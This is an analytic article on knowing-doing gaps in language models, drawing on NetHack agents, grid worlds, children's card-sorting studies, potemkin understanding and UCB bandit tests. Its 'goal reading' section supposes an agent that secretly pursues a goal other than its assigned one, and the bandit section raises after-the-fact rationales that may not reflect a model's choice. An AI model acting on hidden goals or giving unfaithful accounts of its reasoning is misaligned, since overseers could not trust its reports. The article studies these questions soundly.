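# Knowing-doing gaps in language models that state facts correctly but act against them

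## What the gap is and three ways to explain it

A language model shows a knowing-doing gap when it states or computes a relevant fact correctly and then takes an action that the fact counts against. In a grid-world experiment, where a model steers a figure around a grid of squares, researchers recorded a model correctly writing that the cell to its right was a wall and then making the useless move right. Papers also use the terms "belief-action gap" and "say-do gap", and describe the mismatch in games, simulated businesses and ordinary rule-following.

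The gap matters because the easiest way to find out what a language model knows is to ask it. If correct answers reliably came with correct actions, a quiz about warehouses would show how well the model could run one. When a model's actions don't match its answers, the quiz is a less reliable guide to its performance. The right remedy then depends on why the model acted wrongly, whether by mistake or because doing so served some purpose.

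A language model only produces text, so engineers wrap it in code to make it act. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt their next actions. They call the wrapping code the harness. It builds the prompt, reads the model's reply, calls outside tools, keeps track of the current state and repeats the cycle. In the wall example, the harness sends the model a description of the grid, finds the word "right" in the reply and moves the figure. That move is the action, and any reasoning the model writes before it is the rationale.

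### Rotten food and the wrong staircase

Two papers from late 2024 brought the phrase "knowing-doing gap" into use for language models. The better known, *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024), tested a range of models on six games. The easiest, BabyAI, is a small grid world that people solve in seconds. The hardest, NetHack, is a dungeon game with permanent death and a new random layout every time, and it takes people years to learn. At each step, the model received the recent history of the game and a text description of its surroundings, and was asked only for the next action.

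The NetHack agents died early, often in ways that a beginner's guide warns against. They ate rotten food, choked from overeating even though the prompt advised against it, and climbed the staircase on the first level, which leads out of the dungeon and ends the game. Yet when Paglieri and colleagues asked about rotten food or the staircase in a separate conversation, the models described the danger correctly.

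The team asked seven models five questions: whether eating rotten food has consequences, whether eating too much does, what happens if you go up the stairs on level 1, whether it is a good idea to use a wand of invisibility on a monster, and whether it is a good idea to pray to an angered god. They graded each answer by hand, once for the facts and once for whether it concluded that a player should avoid the action. They then checked whether the agent avoided the mistake in play.

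The clearest gap involves rotten food. All seven models concluded, at least in part, that a player should avoid it, but five of the seven agents ate it. The staircase result is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Six of the seven agents left the dungeon by the staircase, but four of those six models had also drawn the wrong conclusion about it when asked, so they show no gap between knowing and doing.

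The other paper, *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models could learn a task from expert demonstrations in the prompt, with as many as 512 full episodes where they fitted. The tasks included chess, tic-tac-toe, crosswords, an Atari shooting game and a simple grid world. In chess the models almost always lost to the weakest setting of the program Stockfish, which the team had weakened further, and extra demonstrations didn't help. Ruoss and colleagues contrast this with the detailed chess expertise that the same models display in conversation, and they use the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term "know-how" for what is missing. Their introduction assumes the conversational expertise, so *LMAct* is better evidence that the models play badly than that they know chess well. All but one of the models did well when asked to replay a demonstration that was in the prompt, so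 an inability to produce moves in the right format doesn't explain the chess losses.

All of these models are now old. On BALROG's NetHack scale, 0% is the starting position and 100% is winning; a score in between is the estimated chance that a human player who got that far would go on to win. The best model of 2024, o1-preview, averaged 1.57%, and BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page lists GPT-4o at 0.37%. By 2026 the best single game on the official leaderboard stood at 20.61%, played by GPT-6 Astra, according to Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*. Their own agent, which could search a complete log of its past moves with code, reached 25.7% in one game. When it played five games in a row on the same dungeon seed and kept the log throughout, its best result was 40.8%. (These are best runs, so they flatter the comparison with the 2024 averages.)

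Models can now solve most of the easier games. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a paper on agents that learn reusable skills, used only one of BALROG's five BabyAI tasks because a simple baseline agent already solved the other four. Several models now clear all eight opening levels of Baba Is You, the puzzle game behind another BALROG task, in a test that the software company Quesma published as *baba is aug 2026* (2026). These results don't show directly that the gap has closed, since a game score doesn't record what the agent knew when it made a bad move, but they do mean that the rotten-food result is no longer a reliable description of current models.

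### How can anyone tell that a model knows?

BALROG asked the model in a separate session. This takes little effort and gives the model every chance to show what it has learned, but the question also helps it answer. "Are there any consequences of eating rotten food?" picks out the relevant fact and hints at the answer, while an agent in the middle of a game has to think of the danger unprompted and recognise that the item in its pack is rotten. In the grid, a model might correctly explain in a fresh chat that figures can't pass through walls, but that wouldn't show whether the agent noticed the wall beside it.

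Researchers can instead look for the statement in the rationale that comes with the action. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simple choice problem and found that 87% of rationales were correct. When the rationale was correct, 64% of the actions were still "greedy", meaning that the model took the highest-reward option among those it had already tried. Failure to recall the fact can't explain these cases, because the model wrote it just before acting. But a rationale may have little to do with the choice. The model could write "there is a wall to my right" and then move right because its last six moves were also "right". It may even have copied the statement, since BALROG's text descriptions include phrases such as "a wall 2 steps to the left", which a model can repeat without understanding walls.

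The third method skips the model's words altogether. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small separate classifier that tries to read a fact off them. To build one for the wall example, researchers would record the activations at thousands of steps, label each step "wall on the right" or "no wall on the right", and fit a formula such as

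P(wall on the right) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the fitting procedure chooses, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on steps it has never seen, the activations carry the information, whether or not the model ever mentions it.

Decoding knowledge this way can reveal things that a model doesn't state, without the influence of a leading question, but it doesn't show whether the model uses them. The model received a description of the grid, so its activations probably retain some trace of the wall, and the classifier may be combining pieces of information that the model never combines. A stronger test changes the activations along the direction that the probe found and checks whether the action changes too. If the agent moves right just as often after the edit, what the probe found probably played little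 part in the decision.

### Putting a number on the gap

One collision after a correct report is an anecdote. To measure the gap, count the steps at which the model's statement was correct and ask how many of them ended in a wrong action:

P(wrong action | correct statement) = (steps with a correct statement and a wrong action) ÷ (steps with a correct statement)

The vertical bar means "given". This rate is hard to interpret without the error rate when the statement is wrong or missing. Suppose a wall is to the agent's right at 200 steps. The agent reports the wall correctly at 160 of them but still moves right at 24 of those 160, or 15%. It misreports the cell or doesn't mention it at the other 40, and moves right at 20 of those, or 50%. The agent hits the wall far less often when it reports the wall correctly, but the remaining 15% still needs an explanation.

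If the agent also collides at 15% of the remaining steps, the headline figure stays the same, but the agent walks into walls equally often whatever it writes. Calling that a failure to act on knowledge assumes that the statement was connected to the action. It also helps to separate false statements from missing ones, because an agent that acts on its own words should collide most often after falsely reporting that the way is clear.

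Readers can easily confuse this rate with the share of wrong actions that follow a correct statement. In the first version of the example, that share is 24 out of 44 collisions, or 55%. Suppose a better model reports the wall correctly at 196 of the 200 steps, then collides at 10 of those steps and at two of the other four. It hits walls about a quarter as often, but 10 of its 12 collisions, or 83%, follow a correct report. A reader who saw only that figure would think the gap had grown.

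BALROG's questionnaire allows a rough version of the proper comparison. Across the seven models and five questions, the agent met the situation that the question described in 24 cases. It made the mistake in 9 of the 17 cases where the model, when asked, had reached a conclusion that was at least partly right, and in 6 of the 7 where the model's conclusion was wrong. Grading the models on their facts instead of their conclusions shrinks the contrast to 8 of 14 against 7 of 10.

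These numbers are tiny, and each mark covers an agent's whole set of games, in which it may have encountered rotten food once or many times. Stronger models may also give better answers and play better for unrelated reasons. The same problem could arise within a single model, because the steps where an agent describes the wall correctly may just be the easy ones. Inserting a correct statement into the rationale at randomly chosen steps would avoid this problem.

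### Ignorance, weak competence, or another goal

If the measurement is sound and the agent keeps walking into walls it has correctly reported, there are three broad ways to explain this.

On the *ignorance reading*, the model states the fact correctly but lacks knowledge it could act on. It may have copied the word "wall" without connecting it to the idea that walls block movement. Or it may take "right" to mean the figure's own right hand when in the game it means the right side of the screen. If so, supplying the missing information should close the gap. Adding a sentence such as "moving into a wall leaves you where you are" should stop the collisions without further training. LMAct does little to rule out this reading, because its prompts contained demonstrations but no description of the task or its rules.

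On the *weak-competence reading*, the agent has the knowledge and is trying to do its assigned task, but fails to choose the right action. It may fall back on habit. In LMAct's Atari game, models tended to repeat their last action, but holding down the fire button produces only a single shot. No model beat a player that pressed buttons at random. An agent may also lose track of what it is doing over a long task. If this reading is right, practice or better conditions, such as more room to reason or a better memory, should close the gap without new facts or a change in the agent's goal. Practice could mean reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards or penalises a model's own outputs by their results.

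Recent work on memory fits this reading fairly well. In *AutoMem*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a mid-sized open model files for keeping notes. They had a stronger model improve the filing system and the prompts, then trained a separate copy of the mid-sized model to handle the notes. The copy that chose the moves kept its original weights. Its score rose from 25% to 51% on the survival game Crafter, from 7.5% to 30% on a set of smaller dungeon tasks, and from 0.42% to 1.85% on NetHack. Frontier models show something similar on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps.

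Memory is an imperfect test, though. A note that the east corridor is a dead end helps the agent stay organised, but it also preserves a fact the agent would otherwise have lost, so the ignorance reading could account for part of the improvement. The overall scores also show only that the agents played better, not how often an agent still acted against something it had just stated correctly.

On the *goal reading*, the agent has both the knowledge and the skill, but it acts against what it knows because it is pursuing a different goal. Suppose the grid has no "wait" command and there is a monster in the corridor to the left. The agent can then stay still by walking into the wall, which looks like a mistake to someone who assumes it is heading for the exit. If this reading is right, the collisions will stop once they no longer serve the other goal. With the monster removed, the agent will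 go straight to the exit without needing more facts or practice.

Without a change of that sort, the same collision could come from an agent pursuing an unexpected goal well or the assigned goal badly. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. The NetHack staircase is an example. BALROG's prompt told the agents to get as far as possible in the game. Four of the models also misjudged the staircase when asked, so ignorance is enough to explain what their agents did. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model had at least partly reached the right conclusion, but their agents left the dungeon too. They could have been exploring badly or escaping the monsters, and we can't tell which from the published marks.

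## Whether a correct answer shows knowledge: card sorting and concept definitions

The first explanation to check is ignorance, because a model can't fail to use knowledge it never had. Developmental psychologists faced the same problem in the 1990s with three-year-olds who could say where a card should go but then put it somewhere else. Part of this mismatch came from the questions the psychologists asked.

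### Red rabbits and blue boats

In the Dimensional Change Card Sort, a child sits in front of two trays. One shows a blue rabbit and the other a red boat. The cards to sort show red rabbits and blue boats, so every card matches one tray by colour and the other by shape. The child first sorts five cards by colour. The experimenter then tells the child to sort by shape instead, and repeats the new rules before each of the next five cards.

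After the switch, most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour. *The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1995 experiment in which every child sorted the first five cards correctly, but 65% of the three- to four-year-olds failed after the switch. Among five-year-olds, 75% passed. In 89% of cases, a child sorted all five of the later cards correctly or all five incorrectly.

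Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) asked children who were still sorting by the old rule, colour, about the new rule, shape: "Where do the boats go in the shape game?" Almost all pointed to the correct tray, but nearly all sorted by colour again when the experimenter told them to play the shape game. The error wasn't just a habitual hand movement, because children also made it in a version where they kept their hands still and named a box aloud, either Ernie's or Big Bird's. A child would say that rabbits went in Ernie's box in the shape game, then assign the next red rabbit to Big Bird's.

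Munakata and Yerys (2001) noticed that the question behind this apparent knowing-doing gap was easier than the sorting. "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" mentions only a shape, whereas the card shows a *red* truck, whose colour matches the wrong tray. When they asked three- to four-year-olds where the *red* trucks go in the shape game, the children often got the question wrong too, and the gap between knowledge and action disappeared.

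A child may not need the rule to answer the simple question. *Helping children apply their knowledge to their behavior on a dimension-switching task* (Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond, 2003) points out that only one of the trays shows a truck, so a child can answer by looking for it. Similarly, a model can answer correctly by copying "a wall 2 steps to the left" from its prompt.

### Did the children lack the knowledge?

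Munakata and Yerys showed that the easy question overstated what the children knew. But the children may still have known the rule and failed the harder question because the word "red" distracted them, just as the red picture did.

Kirkham and colleagues favour this explanation and call the problem "attentional inertia", meaning that children keep attending to whichever feature mattered first. They tested 119 children aged three and four on variants of the task. In one, the experimenter asked each child "What shape is this one?" instead of saying "Here is a truck". Most three-year-olds now sorted correctly (78%, by Zelazo and colleagues' account), although they had received no more information than in the standard version. In another variant, the sorted cards stayed face up in the trays, which kept the old colour scheme in view, and four-year-olds, who usually pass, did worse. You would expect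 neither result if the children simply didn't know the rule. Naming the card may help less than the 78% suggests, though. When Towse and colleagues (2000) tried something similar with children who had already failed, only about a third went on to sort correctly.

Yuko Munakata and her colleagues instead describe the knowledge as weak. In their view, a faint memory of the new rule is enough to answer a question that has no tempting wrong answer, but not enough to overcome the old rule. Blackwell and colleagues (2009) describe similar behaviour in six-year-olds who have to switch from judging a speaker's mood by the words to judging it by the tone of voice. The children can answer questions about the tone rules but still judge by the words. If knowledge comes in degrees, there is no sharp boundary between "ignorance" and "weak competence", and asking whether the child really knows the rule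 may not help much.

One gap remained after a partial attempt at matching. In *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action*, Zelazo and Reznick (1991) used a single pair of rules with no switch. Things found inside the house went in one box, and things found outside went in the other. Children of 31 and 33.5 months were better at saying whether a snowman belongs inside or outside than at putting the snowman in the right box. By 36 months they did both equally well. Extra help with remembering the rules made no difference.

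In a 1995 follow-up, the experimenter went further, repeating both rules and saying that the card showed something that goes outside. Children of 32 months still couldn't sort ten cards reliably, and they usually made mistakes by choosing the box they had just used. Naming the category and choosing the box aren't perfectly matched tasks, since naming takes one step fewer. But the child had heard everything needed to choose correctly, so the failure looks more like weak competence, and it resembles the repeated button presses in LMAct's Atari game.

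### Asking a model a fair question

A question that tests what a language model knows should be as hard as the action it is compared with, and include the same distractions. To check what a NetHack agent knows about rotten food, researchers could give the model the full game screen, a pack of a dozen items, a hunger warning and the last twenty moves, then ask which items are unsafe to eat.

Suppose a model answers the easy question correctly 95% of the time, answers the matched question correctly 62% of the time and acts correctly 60% of the time. The apparent gap then splits into two parts:

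easy question − action = (easy question − matched question) + (matched question − action)

95 − 60 = (95 − 62) + (62 − 60)

Of the 35 percentage points, 33 come from the question being too easy. The remaining 2 could understate how often the model's answers and actions disagree, because it might answer correctly at some steps and act correctly at others. Comparing the answer with the action at each step, as with the walls in the grid, is better because it would show these disagreements.

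The question prompt should match the action prompt in conflict as well as length. If an agent has just moved right six times, the question prompt should include those six moves too. Researchers can also show a model another agent's game and ask whether the last move was a mistake. This follows a 1999 version of the card task by Jacques, Zelazo and colleagues, in which children watched a puppet sort the cards and judged it correct when it stuck to the old rule and wrong when it switched properly.

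This approach has a limit, because asking the model "What is the best move here?" on the same screen with the same history is almost the same task as having it choose the move. If it answers "right" both times, it shows no gap, however bad the move is. But the small difference between the tasks is still useful. A model that is ignorant or distracted should tend to get both wrong, whereas a model with another goal could correctly name the best move for the assigned task and then make a different one.

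### Potemkin understanding

For abstract concepts, the counterpart of the easy card-sorting question is a request for a definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this test works for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining haikus and when writing them. Because human misunderstandings are consistent in this way, a correct definition is a good sign that a person can also use the concept correctly. That inference fails if a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would.

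The formal version goes as follows. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* S is a minimal set of strings such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with f* everywhere. A model has *potemkin understanding* when

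f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

The experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. The team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted each concept, write an example under extra constraints, and edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting. The *potemkin rate* is the proportion of wrong answers in these tasks on concepts that the model had defined correctly.

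| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers wrong | Range of potemkin rates across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27.5% | 0.47–0.66 |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23–0.62 |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29–0.52 |

The classification figure is double the models' error rate, because guessing gets half of those questions right and the team wanted 1 to mean chance performance. The undoubled error rate was lower than on the other two tasks.

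In one striking failure, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. But for several reasons, the overall rates don't necessarily show that the models didn't understand the concepts.

The main problem is the one Munakata and Yerys found, that the two tests may not be equally hard. Defining Pareto optimality takes a sentence (no player can do better without another doing worse), but one of the generation tasks asked for a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, sometimes with no payoff used twice. A student could know the definition and still get that wrong. The results by subject also suggest that difficulty matters. Gemini 2.0 failed every game theory generation task but only 18% of the psychology ones, despite having defined the concepts correctly in both. Mancoridis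 and colleagues considered whether the tasks were too hard and concluded from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. Testing people on the same tasks would have been a better check.

Some of the "wrong" answers may also be disputable. For the psychology questions, the models had to say whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 got about 41% of these wrong, compared with 9% in game theory, where the answers are much more clear-cut.

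The formal definition is also too strict to distinguish a misunderstanding from a slip, since misclassifying a single haiku makes f differ from f*. People who understand haikus sometimes miscount syllables too, but the framework treats human understanding as free of slips. A follow-up analysis is similarly strict. It required some correct classifications as well as a definition before crediting a model with the keystone, which helped only modestly. But it counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time would do so only about 35% of the time, if its errors were independent.

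Only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, so there is hardly any comparison group for testing whether models use a concept better when they define it correctly.

A second test avoids some of these problems. The team had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether the text was an example. This needs no outside judge and is much closer to a matched question. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%, which is good evidence that their grasp of the concepts was unstable. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length before answering, contradicted themselves 2% of the time or less. But DeepSeek-R1 failed about half of its editing tasks, so consistency on this test did not guarantee that a model could use the concept properly.

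The paper's highest overall figure, 0.62, comes from an automated test in which models graded their own answers to questions they had written. It is also a doubled error rate, so the model's grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. The team presents the figure as a lower bound, arguing that any disagreement reveals a misunderstanding somewhere. That seems too strong, because for half of the test the model had to insert a subtle error into an answer and later mark the answer wrong. If the edit left the answer correct and the model rightly approved it, this counted as a failure of understanding, though the model had only failed to follow an instruction. On this test o3-mini scored 0.66, compared with 0.03 for self-contradiction.

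These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and they differ so much from one another that the rates may not hold for 2026 models. Whatever the exact rates, a model can define a concept correctly without being able to do everything that a person who gave the same definition could do.

### Saying one thing and acting as if it were false

Whether the three-year-old believes that rabbits now go in the other tray depends partly on what a belief is. If sincerely saying so is enough, the child believes it but fails to act on it. If actions reveal what someone really believes, the child does not believe it.

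The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects both answers in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). On his dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to do, think and feel a range of things that fit that belief. A driver might read that the bridge on the way to work has closed, and tell anyone who asks, but still drive towards it the next morning out of habit. This driver has some of the dispositions that go with believing the bridge is closed, but lacks others. For Schwitzgebel, this is an in-between case. Once we have described what the driver would say and do in various situations, there is no further fact about whether the driver "really" believes the bridge is closed.

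This suits the experiments rather well. The three-year-old answers the simple question, fails the one about red trucks, corrects the puppet wrongly and often succeeds after naming the shape. That list is more informative than a verdict on whether the child knows the rule. The same goes for a model that can define a slant rhyme, writes a bad one and then notices the mistake. (Schwitzgebel's dispositions include feelings such as surprise, and it's unclear what would count as these in a language model.)

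The dispositional account is limited here because what people do depends on what they want as well as on what they believe. A stunt driver who heads for the closed bridge to jump the gap fully believes that the bridge is closed. So before calling a model an in-between believer because of how it acts, we have to assume something about its goal. Once we have made that assumption, we can use the account to describe the gap between what the model says and what it does, but not to check whether the assumption is right.

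### Broersen's argument that chatbots don't act on what they know

The ignorance reading usually concerns a particular fact or concept. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, makes a much more general claim: what a chatbot tells you is never the basis for how it behaves, and more training won't change this. He is happy to say that chatbots have knowledge, in the loose sense in which a book contains knowledge. His argument goes roughly like this:

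1. An agent acts on its knowledge only if some mechanism makes its behaviour depend on that knowledge. Had the knowledge been different, the behaviour would probably have been different too.
2. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text. Imagine training one on strange chess books that state the rules wrongly but contain only legal games. It would learn both patterns, so it would recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones.
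3. If a mechanism made the model's play depend on the rules it states, such training couldn't produce this result. So there is no such mechanism.
4. Real chatbots mostly behave in line with what they say because people wrote their training texts, and people's words and behaviour are connected. The model inherits a correlation from its authors without the causal link.
5. More training strengthens the correlation but doesn't turn it into a causal link.

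As everyday evidence, Broersen points to chatbots that recite the rules of chess perfectly and then make illegal moves. But this again pairs an easy question with a hard task. To play from a list of moves, a chatbot has to work out where every piece now stands, and people who know the rules also make illegal moves when they play blindfold. A fairer question would be whether a particular move is legal after a particular sequence of thirty moves.

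Step 3 of the argument doesn't follow. The imaginary chess books show, at most, that some training data would produce a model whose play doesn't depend on its stated rules. Broersen needs to show that all training data would. A model trained on prediction tends to learn whatever helps it predict the text. In the imaginary books, using the stated rules to predict the moves would make its predictions worse, so we should expect it to learn not to use them. In ordinary books, using the rules would improve its predictions, especially for an unfamiliar game with few recorded matches. The thought experiment would therefore have the same result whether or not ordinary models use their stated rules when they play. People can learn false rules as well. Many fluent English speakers will tell you never to end a sentence with a preposition but regularly do it themselves, and we don't conclude from this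 that human behaviour never depends on what people know.

Broersen also weakens his argument considerably in a footnote, where he accepts that when a prompt tells a model how to behave, its behaviour can be based on the knowledge in the prompt. He objects that the model follows the prompt only because it has learned a pattern of obedience, and that prompts create new opportunities for mismatch. But a learned pattern of obedience can still be the mechanism by which that knowledge guides behaviour. And once a model has written "there is a wall to my right" in its rationale, that sentence is part of the text it works from, just like the prompt. The model may ignore the sentence, but nothing in the argument shows that it must. Broersen's argument is stronger for facts that a model would state if asked but hasn't written down, such as the danger of rotten food in BALROG.

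Broersen's claim about training has a similar problem. He argues that rewarding a chatbot for good behaviour can widen the disconnect, because the behaviour then comes from human raters while the knowledge comes from the training texts. That is a fair worry when the raters' reasons never reach the model. It applies less well when the model writes a rationale, acts and receives a reward for the result. Schmied and colleagues used this kind of reinforcement fine-tuning to narrow the gap in bandit problems. Broersen could reply that they had only improved the correlation. But he also says that training hides the disconnect, so good behaviour could not count as evidence against his claim.

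His contrast between people and models is also less sharp than he suggests. He says that people who are shown a contradiction reflect and then change either their behaviour or their view. But some three-year-olds keep sorting by the old rule even after an experimenter tells them they're wrong, and most children have grown out of this by five. This shows that a persistent gap between knowing and doing at one stage needn't be permanent. It doesn't show that training will close the gap in a model, because children's brains mature in ways that a chatbot's network doesn't.

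The argument is still a useful warning that words and actions can agree without one causing the other. His first step suggests a test, which is to change what the model knows and see whether its behaviour changes too. Researchers could train a model on a plain statement that bishops now move like rooks, leave out any games played that way, and then ask it to play. If it starts moving its bishops along ranks and files without first writing down the new rule, its play depends on something it learned only as a statement.

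## Bandit problems: computing the best option and choosing another

Bandit problems make it easier to check whether a model acts on what it has written, because a short formula gives the right action at every step. The figure of 64% greedy actions mentioned earlier comes from one of these problems.

The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. A player has a fixed number of turns and a choice of several machines, or "arms", with different average payouts. The player doesn't know the averages and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Regret measures how much the player loses compared with someone who knew the best machine from the start:

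regret after T turns = (μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + … + (μ* − μ_T)

Here μ* is the average payout of the best machine, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the average payouts of the machines the player chose on turns 1, 2 and so on.

Exploitation means playing the machine that has paid best so far, and exploration means playing another one to learn about it. A player who only exploits may spend all evening at a mediocre machine because it happened to pay out early, while one who only explores keeps putting coins into machines they already know are bad.

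### One step of the UCB rule

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, balances the two by giving every arm a score and choosing the arm with the highest one:

UCB(a) = average payout of a so far + α × √(ln t ÷ N(a))

In this formula, t is the number of turns so far, N(a) is how many times the player has chosen arm a, and α sets how much weight exploration gets. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the arm. An arm the player has never tried has N(a) = 0, and by convention its score is infinite, so UCB tries every arm once before comparing averages.

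Suppose there are three buttons instead of slot machines, the player has pressed ten times, and α is √2:

| Button | Presses | Average payout | Bonus | UCB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.68 |
| Blue | 4 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Green | 0 | unknown | infinite | infinite |

UCB presses green, even though red has given good rewards. If green gives 0.3, its score drops from infinity to 2.49, which is still the highest, so UCB presses it again. If the next two presses give 0.1 and 0.2, green's score falls to 1.51 and UCB goes back to red, which now scores 1.72.

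### What Gemma 2 computed and what it pressed

Schmied and colleagues gave this kind of problem to Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. The prompt described a room of coloured buttons and told the model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute each button's score and choose accordingly. The model played 64 games of 50 presses each and could write a long rationale before every press.

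The team counted a rationale as correct if the button the model scored highest did have the highest UCB score, even if the exact values didn't match. They then labelled each press "optimal" if the model chose the button with the highest UCB score, "greedy" if it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, and "other" otherwise. A press that met both the optimal and greedy criteria counted as optimal. In the three-button example, green is optimal, red is greedy and blue is other.

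The published percentages don't quite agree with each other. Schmied and colleagues put the share of correct rationales at 87% in the main text and 89% in an appendix, and the share of greedy actions at 58% in one place and 64% in another. These discrepancies were in the April 2025 version and are still there in the one published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The full breakdown, in percentages, clears up most of the confusion:

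| | Optimal | Greedy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 21.6 | 58.1 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Incorrect rationale | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The six cells add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all steps. The model computed correctly and then chose greedily at 58% of all steps. As a share of the steps with a correct rationale, that is 64%, against 24% for optimal choices and 12% for the rest. (The caption describes the 58% as a share of correct rationales, which is a mistake. The cells also put correct rationales at about 90%, which matches neither 87% nor 89%.)

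The table also lets us compare the model's choices after correct and incorrect rationales, which BALROG's questionnaire allowed only roughly. The model chose a non-optimal button after 76% of its correct rationales and 94% of its incorrect ones. It chose better when its rationale was correct, but most of those choices were still wrong by the UCB rule.

### How one neglected button becomes forty mistakes

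"Greedy" and "optimal" can differ only when the model has never pressed the button with the highest score. Once it has tried every button, the best one it has tried is the best overall, so choosing it counts as optimal. Every greedy press in the table therefore happened while at least one button was untried.

This makes the failure narrower than "the model computes the best option and picks another" suggests, and it lets the same omission count many times. For example, an agent could follow UCB perfectly in a ten-button game except that it never presses purple. Its first nine presses go to new buttons and count as optimal. Purple then has an infinite score for the remaining 41 steps, so the agent's choices in those steps all count as greedy, giving a greedy rate of 82%.

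Gemma's 58% could likewise come from a few buttons that it neglected for most of each game. The table shows that at least 65% of its steps came before it had tried every button, whereas a UCB player with ten buttons would have tried them all within ten steps, or 20% of the game. Counting the games that ended with untried buttons would better measure how often the model failed independently.

The "knowing" part is also easier than it sounds. When a button is missing from the history, the model can find the highest score just by noticing which colour is missing and writing "infinite" beside it, without computing any logarithms or square roots. As with the question about trucks in the card-sorting task, a correct answer may require much less than the full rule.

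The one response that Schmied and colleagues print is a good example. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It calculated scores of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, where its own formula gives 1.58 and 1.62. It then gave all the other buttons an infinite score, with the comment "We'll explore these later", but wrote that green had the highest score. After choosing green, it wrote that the untried buttons had high priority but that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

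This rationale lists the scores correctly but draws a false conclusion from them. Whether a grader marks it correct depends on whether they check the list of scores or the sentence naming the best button. If many of the other rationales were like this, the model often went wrong before it chose an action, when it had to pick the largest number from a short list. That would be weak reasoning, and its button press would follow from the conclusion it had just reached.

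"We'll explore these later" could also mean that the model planned to collect a decent reward now and take risks afterwards. But the model gave this explanation after choosing, and may have produced it to fit the choice. In separate runs without the UCB instructions, the 2B and 27B Gemma models mostly stopped trying new buttons early on, and doubling the game to 100 steps didn't get them to resume.

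Ignorance of the rule is a poor explanation for the 27B model's choices. Schmied and colleagues tried prompts that told it to prioritise untried buttons, and others that hinted that a button with an infinite score is always better than one with a finite score. If ignorance were the problem, these prompts should have helped, but the results stayed much the same.

### Was the greedy choice a bad one?

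Calling the button with the highest UCB score "optimal" assumes that following UCB is the best way to play. Gemma was instructed to follow the rule, so its greedy presses were wrong by that measure. But the standard button prompt also sets the goal of earning the highest total reward over 50 steps, which can conflict with following UCB.

They conflict most clearly on the last press, when there is no time left to use anything the player learns. Schmied and colleagues drew each button's true average at random from between 0 and 1, so an untried button paid 0.5 on average. If red really does pay 0.8, spending the final press on an untried button costs 0.3 on average. UCB presses the untried button anyway, because its formula takes no account of how many turns remain. (The model wasn't told the range of averages either, so it couldn't have worked out the exact cost.)

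With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the 9B and 27B models ended with less regret than UCB. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game. They are probably right that UCB would win a longer one, but the models had only 50 presses. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) similarly reports that models trained to imitate UCB learned to outperform it by exploiting more.

The goal reading could explain some of this behavior. A model optimizing for total reward instead of following UCB as instructed would make some of the same greedy choices, and late in the game they might be good ones. But it usually wouldn't limit itself to a handful of buttons after ten presses, when it still had forty presses left to benefit from finding a better one.

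### Greediness and copying

Schmied and colleagues also had several models play without the UCB instructions and counted how many of the buttons they tried. With 10 buttons, Gemma 2 2B tried 40% on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families also stopped exploring early.

All three sizes of Gemma tried only about 25% of the ten buttons when they had to answer without writing any reasoning first. This result is better explained by weak competence than by a settled preference for safe rewards. Writing out its reasoning should help a model that struggles to work out what to do, but there is no obvious reason why it should make a cautious model explore more.

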